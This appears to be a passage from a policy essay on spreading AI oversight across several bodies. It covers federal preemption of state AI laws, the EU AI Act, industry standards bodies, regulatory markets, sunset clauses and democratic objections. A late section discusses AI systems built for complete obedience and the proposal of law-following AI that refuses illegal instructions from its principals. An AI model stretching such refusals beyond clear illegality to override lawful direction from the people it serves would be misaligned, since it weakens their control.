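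Bodies that divide authority often share a budget, a supreme court or a governing party, so a single event could capture all of them. Suppose three bodies face a 10% chance of such an event, and otherwise each has a separate one-in-nine chance of being captured. Each body's total risk of capture is then 20%.

| | Independent risks | 10% chance of a shared event | All fall together or not at all |
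|---|---|---|---|
| All three captured | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| At least two captured | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| At least one captured | 48.8% | 36.8% | 20% |

The shared event makes it almost 13 times as likely that all three bodies will be captured. Adding a fourth body exposed to the same event would lower the probability that all are captured only from 10.1% to 10.0%. Finding one body that the event cannot affect would be much more useful.

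### American states and federal preemption

The United States has the clearest example of redundancy in AI governance. After President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order, California, New York and Illinois passed their own disclosure laws. Their modest fines limit the harm one state could do by abusing its law.

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would remove this second layer. Federal statutes and regulations authorised by Congress can override conflicting state laws, but a president's order cannot do so by itself. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a tax bill, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then failed to get a similar ban into that year's defence bill. Within days, Trump issued his December 2025 executive order, which set up a litigation task force and threatened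 states' broadband money.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts since then, none of which is a statute. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no authority to do this. The commission's position is somewhat stronger than the president's because it relies on an act of Congress, but a policy statement does not bind judges.

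Colorado changed its law before any court ruled. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change, since Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it. Still, a state already unsure of its law has little reason to pay for a long case against the federal government.

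In Congress, preemption has come as part of a bargain. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published their draft Great American AI Act in June. They argued that AI policy can only last "if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall.

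The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. It has been before House committees since, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers concerning transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI.

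The bill also contains one of the better answers to the June order against Anthropic. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that a developer subject to an emergency order could get a fast hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to a federal court, and Congress would receive a copy of every order. Such an order would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter cited a different ground, possible diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future commerce secretary could probably cite it again.

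If the states lost their power in those three areas, a president who starved the federal regulator of resources would leave nobody to enforce the rules. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which a state could keep any law more protective than the federal one. This would keep the states as a backup, though someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. A state law that required stricter audits but fewer incident reports would be hard to classify.

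Congress could also let states enforce the federal rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave state attorneys general this power over consumer finance, and they kept it when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cut back its work in 2025. Another option is a clause that restores the states' powers whenever the federal regulator misses its deadlines or falls below a minimum number of staff. A president could still deprive the regulator of resources, but any of the fifty states could then regulate in its place.

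Redundancy among states has drawbacks even when it works. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of sentencing software. American states and courts choose these tools separately, so no single failure can compromise the whole system. But no body monitors the tools across states, and jurisdictions do not share data on how well the tools perform. An AI developer's incidents could likewise form a pattern that no single state sees.

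The three state laws are also less independent than they look, because Democrats govern all three states and a single act of Congress or Supreme Court ruling could override all three laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

### Europe as an outside regulator

The winner of an American election cannot repeal the EU's AI Act. The Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and the Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of their global annual turnover. Companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. If they do so for safety tests, Americans get some protection from a regulator that their own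 government doesn't control.

The protection has limits. Washington can threaten tariffs, and a company can keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with models that handle images as well as text. A company can also keep its best model for internal use. In Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought warns that companies may use their strongest systems mainly to speed up their own research. A regulator whose main threat is to close its market has much less influence over systems that aren't for sale.

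Davidson's larger worry is that the United States could cut its allies off from advanced AI. He suggests that the allies bargain for guaranteed access with what they control, such as the Dutch machines needed to make advanced chips. He also suggests they could demand a "kill switch" on American data centres, which he thinks would deter Washington so well that nobody would need to use it. That might be true if one stable ally held the switch, but if three governments each held one, the calculation above gives a 48.8% chance that at least one switch would fall into the wrong hands. Requiring two governments to act together would make misuse much less likely and would still deter Washington from cutting off all its allies.

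### A private standards body

Another way to avoid dependence on one government is to give part of the work to a private body. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

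Under Hassabis's plan, a model would count as frontier-class if it exceeded certain scores on benchmarks, which the body might update every quarter. This would avoid relying on fixed computing thresholds, which become outdated. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would gradually write its own secret tests so that companies could not train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

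FINRA combines both ways of dividing power. The veto over its rules is shared, because FINRA drafts them and the SEC must approve them. Discipline is redundant, because either body can punish a broker. Since the president can dismiss SEC commissioners after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a hostile president could block new rules through the SEC while FINRA's examiners kept visiting firms. This arrangement depends on federal law, which requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA. Hassabis's essay mentions federal oversight but not courts or appeals, and it makes no provision for a government that misuses its oversight.

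Other AI leaders agreed on the need for American rules but not on who should have final authority. Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block a release from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The administration considered the FINRA model in July (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had advised Trump against the idea.

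Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to set up a standards body without the government. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify auditors, but its enforcement powers are not yet clear.

A body without government oversight would be hard for a president to capture, but it would lose most of what makes FINRA effective. A broker that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public, while a developer that leaves the new body could carry on as before, and Meta might never join. Rivals that agree to slow down may also be breaking competition law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that the SEC's supervision protected stock exchanges from an antitrust claim over their fixed commissions. An unsupervised AI body would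 have no similar protection, and an administration that disliked its findings could sue it.

The industry would also fund the body. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA gives public members a majority on its board, but even they can acquire conflicts of interest over time. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that no AI company's money should pay for defining "safe". Companies would fund shared testing equipment, and separate institutions would do the testing. The paper also proposes a single agreement committing companies to provide money and access to unreleased models for several years, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Such a contract is probably the best substitute for a legal duty,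 because a court could enforce it even if the regulator had stopped working.

### Regulators that compete

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a different division of work between government and private bodies. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of some kind of harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these firms. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed the targets. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan included a milder, related idea, independent verification organisations.

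Having several private regulators provides less redundancy than it seems to, because companies choose among them. If each of three regulators independently has a 20% chance of being lax, a company that wants a lax one has a 48.8% chance of finding it. With ten regulators, the chance rises to 89%. The Gujarat experiment suggests assigning regulators at random, although this would remove much of the competition that the proposal depends on.

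A regulatory market also depends on the government that licenses the regulators. The government must measure outcomes, which is hard when the outcome is a catastrophe that has not yet happened, and be willing to punish a lax regulator with powerful clients. A hostile government could license only its allies. The state therefore needs less technical expertise than it does under ordinary regulation, but it must be about as honest.

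### Companies' own promises

A company's voluntary commitments do not depend on a legislature, so a new government cannot repeal them. In the best-known example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that a pause would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on.

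The argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, and the promise was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold under competitive pressure. No court, regulator or customer could object to the change. In the same month, the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and lost its Pentagon business as a result. In this one case, a company kept its commitments better under pressure from a government than under pressure from competitors. A company can still pause without a pledge, but outsiders can't rely on it to do so.

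Governments have done little to make such promises binding. California requires a developer to explain any important change to its safety framework but does not prevent the change. In late September the White House announced a safety pact with the leading companies that has no penalties and leaves the companies to police themselves, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026).

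### Time limits and renewal votes

If a law has an expiry date, its supporters need a majority to keep it, instead of its opponents needing one to repeal it. In the United States, both the House and the Senate have to pass a renewal, so either chamber can end the law by doing nothing, and the president can veto the renewal. An expiry date therefore gives all three a form of veto over keeping the law, and it suits powers whose abuse would be worse than their absence, such as emergency orders against an AI model.

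An expiry date is a poor choice for protective duties. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share information about cyberattacks from some lawsuits, lapsed for about six weeks from 1 October 2025. Congress had failed to renew it during a budget dispute, although no majority had decided that it was a bad law. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have extended it through the 2035 budget year, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

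That draft would also have ended its own preemption of state laws after three years. This is a good use of a time limit because, if Congress deadlocked, power would return to the states and restore redundancy. A president who preferred no regulation could not block this by vetoing a renewal. The risk is that the industry would by then be used to a single rulebook and would lobby hard to keep it.

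### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

Officials' ability to refuse illegal orders is a very old way of dividing power. Davidson told Gultasli that leaders depend on hundreds or thousands of people to carry out their decisions, and that those people can question or delay orders. Governments could remove this check by replacing these people with AI systems built for "complete obedience".

The effect is largest where many people have to cooperate. If an illegal plan needs ten officials and each independently has a 70% chance of obeying, the plan succeeds with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Ten copies of one AI system would almost always make the same decision, so the chance would be about 70%, or 100% if the system were fully obedient.

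Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers design AI agents to obey the law and to refuse illegal instructions from the people they work for. They argue that this matters most for agents with government power. If this worked, the similarity between copies would become an advantage, because every copy would refuse illegal instructions.

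The main objection to law-following AI is that someone still has to decide what the law is. In February 2025 Trump ordered that the president's and the attorney general's opinions on legal questions bind everyone who works for the executive branch. An AI system trained to accept that rule would carry out any order the attorney general had approved. A system that accepted only court rulings would be safer until a ruling party filled the courts with its own judges. Executive aggrandizement also usually works by legal means, so a law-abiding system would help to merge agencies, end officials' terms early and apply new laws just as any other system would. In the terms of Peterson's model, law-following AI would mainly reduce open abuse, with little effect on abuse within the rules.

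Drafters could reduce the problem by limiting refusals to clear cases, such as an order to ignore a court judgment or to interfere with a vote count. The system could carry out doubtful orders but send a record of them to an inspector or a court. Someone outside the executive would also have to check which version of the system the government is using, so that the government could not retrain it secretly. Law-following AI is therefore more useful as an addition to independent courts than as a replacement for them.

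### The democratic case against insulation

The proposals in this section all make it harder for an elected government to do what it wants, and that can be a serious fault. Voters who elect a government to change AI policy have a right to see the policy change. If an industry body sets the standards, or a bipartisan board can block new ones, people who lost the election may keep control of AI policy. Populists often complain that unelected experts have taken decisions away from the public, and in such cases the complaint would be partly true.

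Insulation can also protect weak rules from voters who want stronger ones. Calls to regulate AI grew louder during 2026, according to PYMNTS, and Davidson told Gultasli that American communities are pushing back against new data centres. A populist government responding to these complaints might tighten the rules. A federal law that barred states from adding duties, or a private body run by three of the largest developers, would then hinder safety as well as democracy.

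Public complaints about AI do not show which rules people want. Someone who opposes a data centre may worry about electricity bills or jobs and have no view on biological weapons. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public would not trust a body that tested only for what companies and security agencies fear. A populist government might therefore regulate chatbots and data centres strictly but still stop testing frontier models. The record of populist governments on courts and the press is another reason for caution.

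One proposed compromise is a ratchet. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from an American advocacy group, would let a regulator raise safety standards but never lower them below a level already set. This would stop a captured agency from quietly weakening the rules, and Congress could still change them by an open vote. But a standard that turned out to be useless would stay in force, and an agency that couldn't reverse its decisions might hesitate to set demanding standards.

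In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely offered a better dividing line, arguing that judges should mainly protect the process by which people govern themselves. Applied to AI, this would insulate what voters need to judge a government's policy: publication of test results, access to courts, protection for whistleblowers and equal treatment of companies. Elected politicians would still decide how much risk to accept, which models to cover and whether to slow development down. A government elected to loosen the rules could do so, but it could not hide the test results showing what it had permitted.
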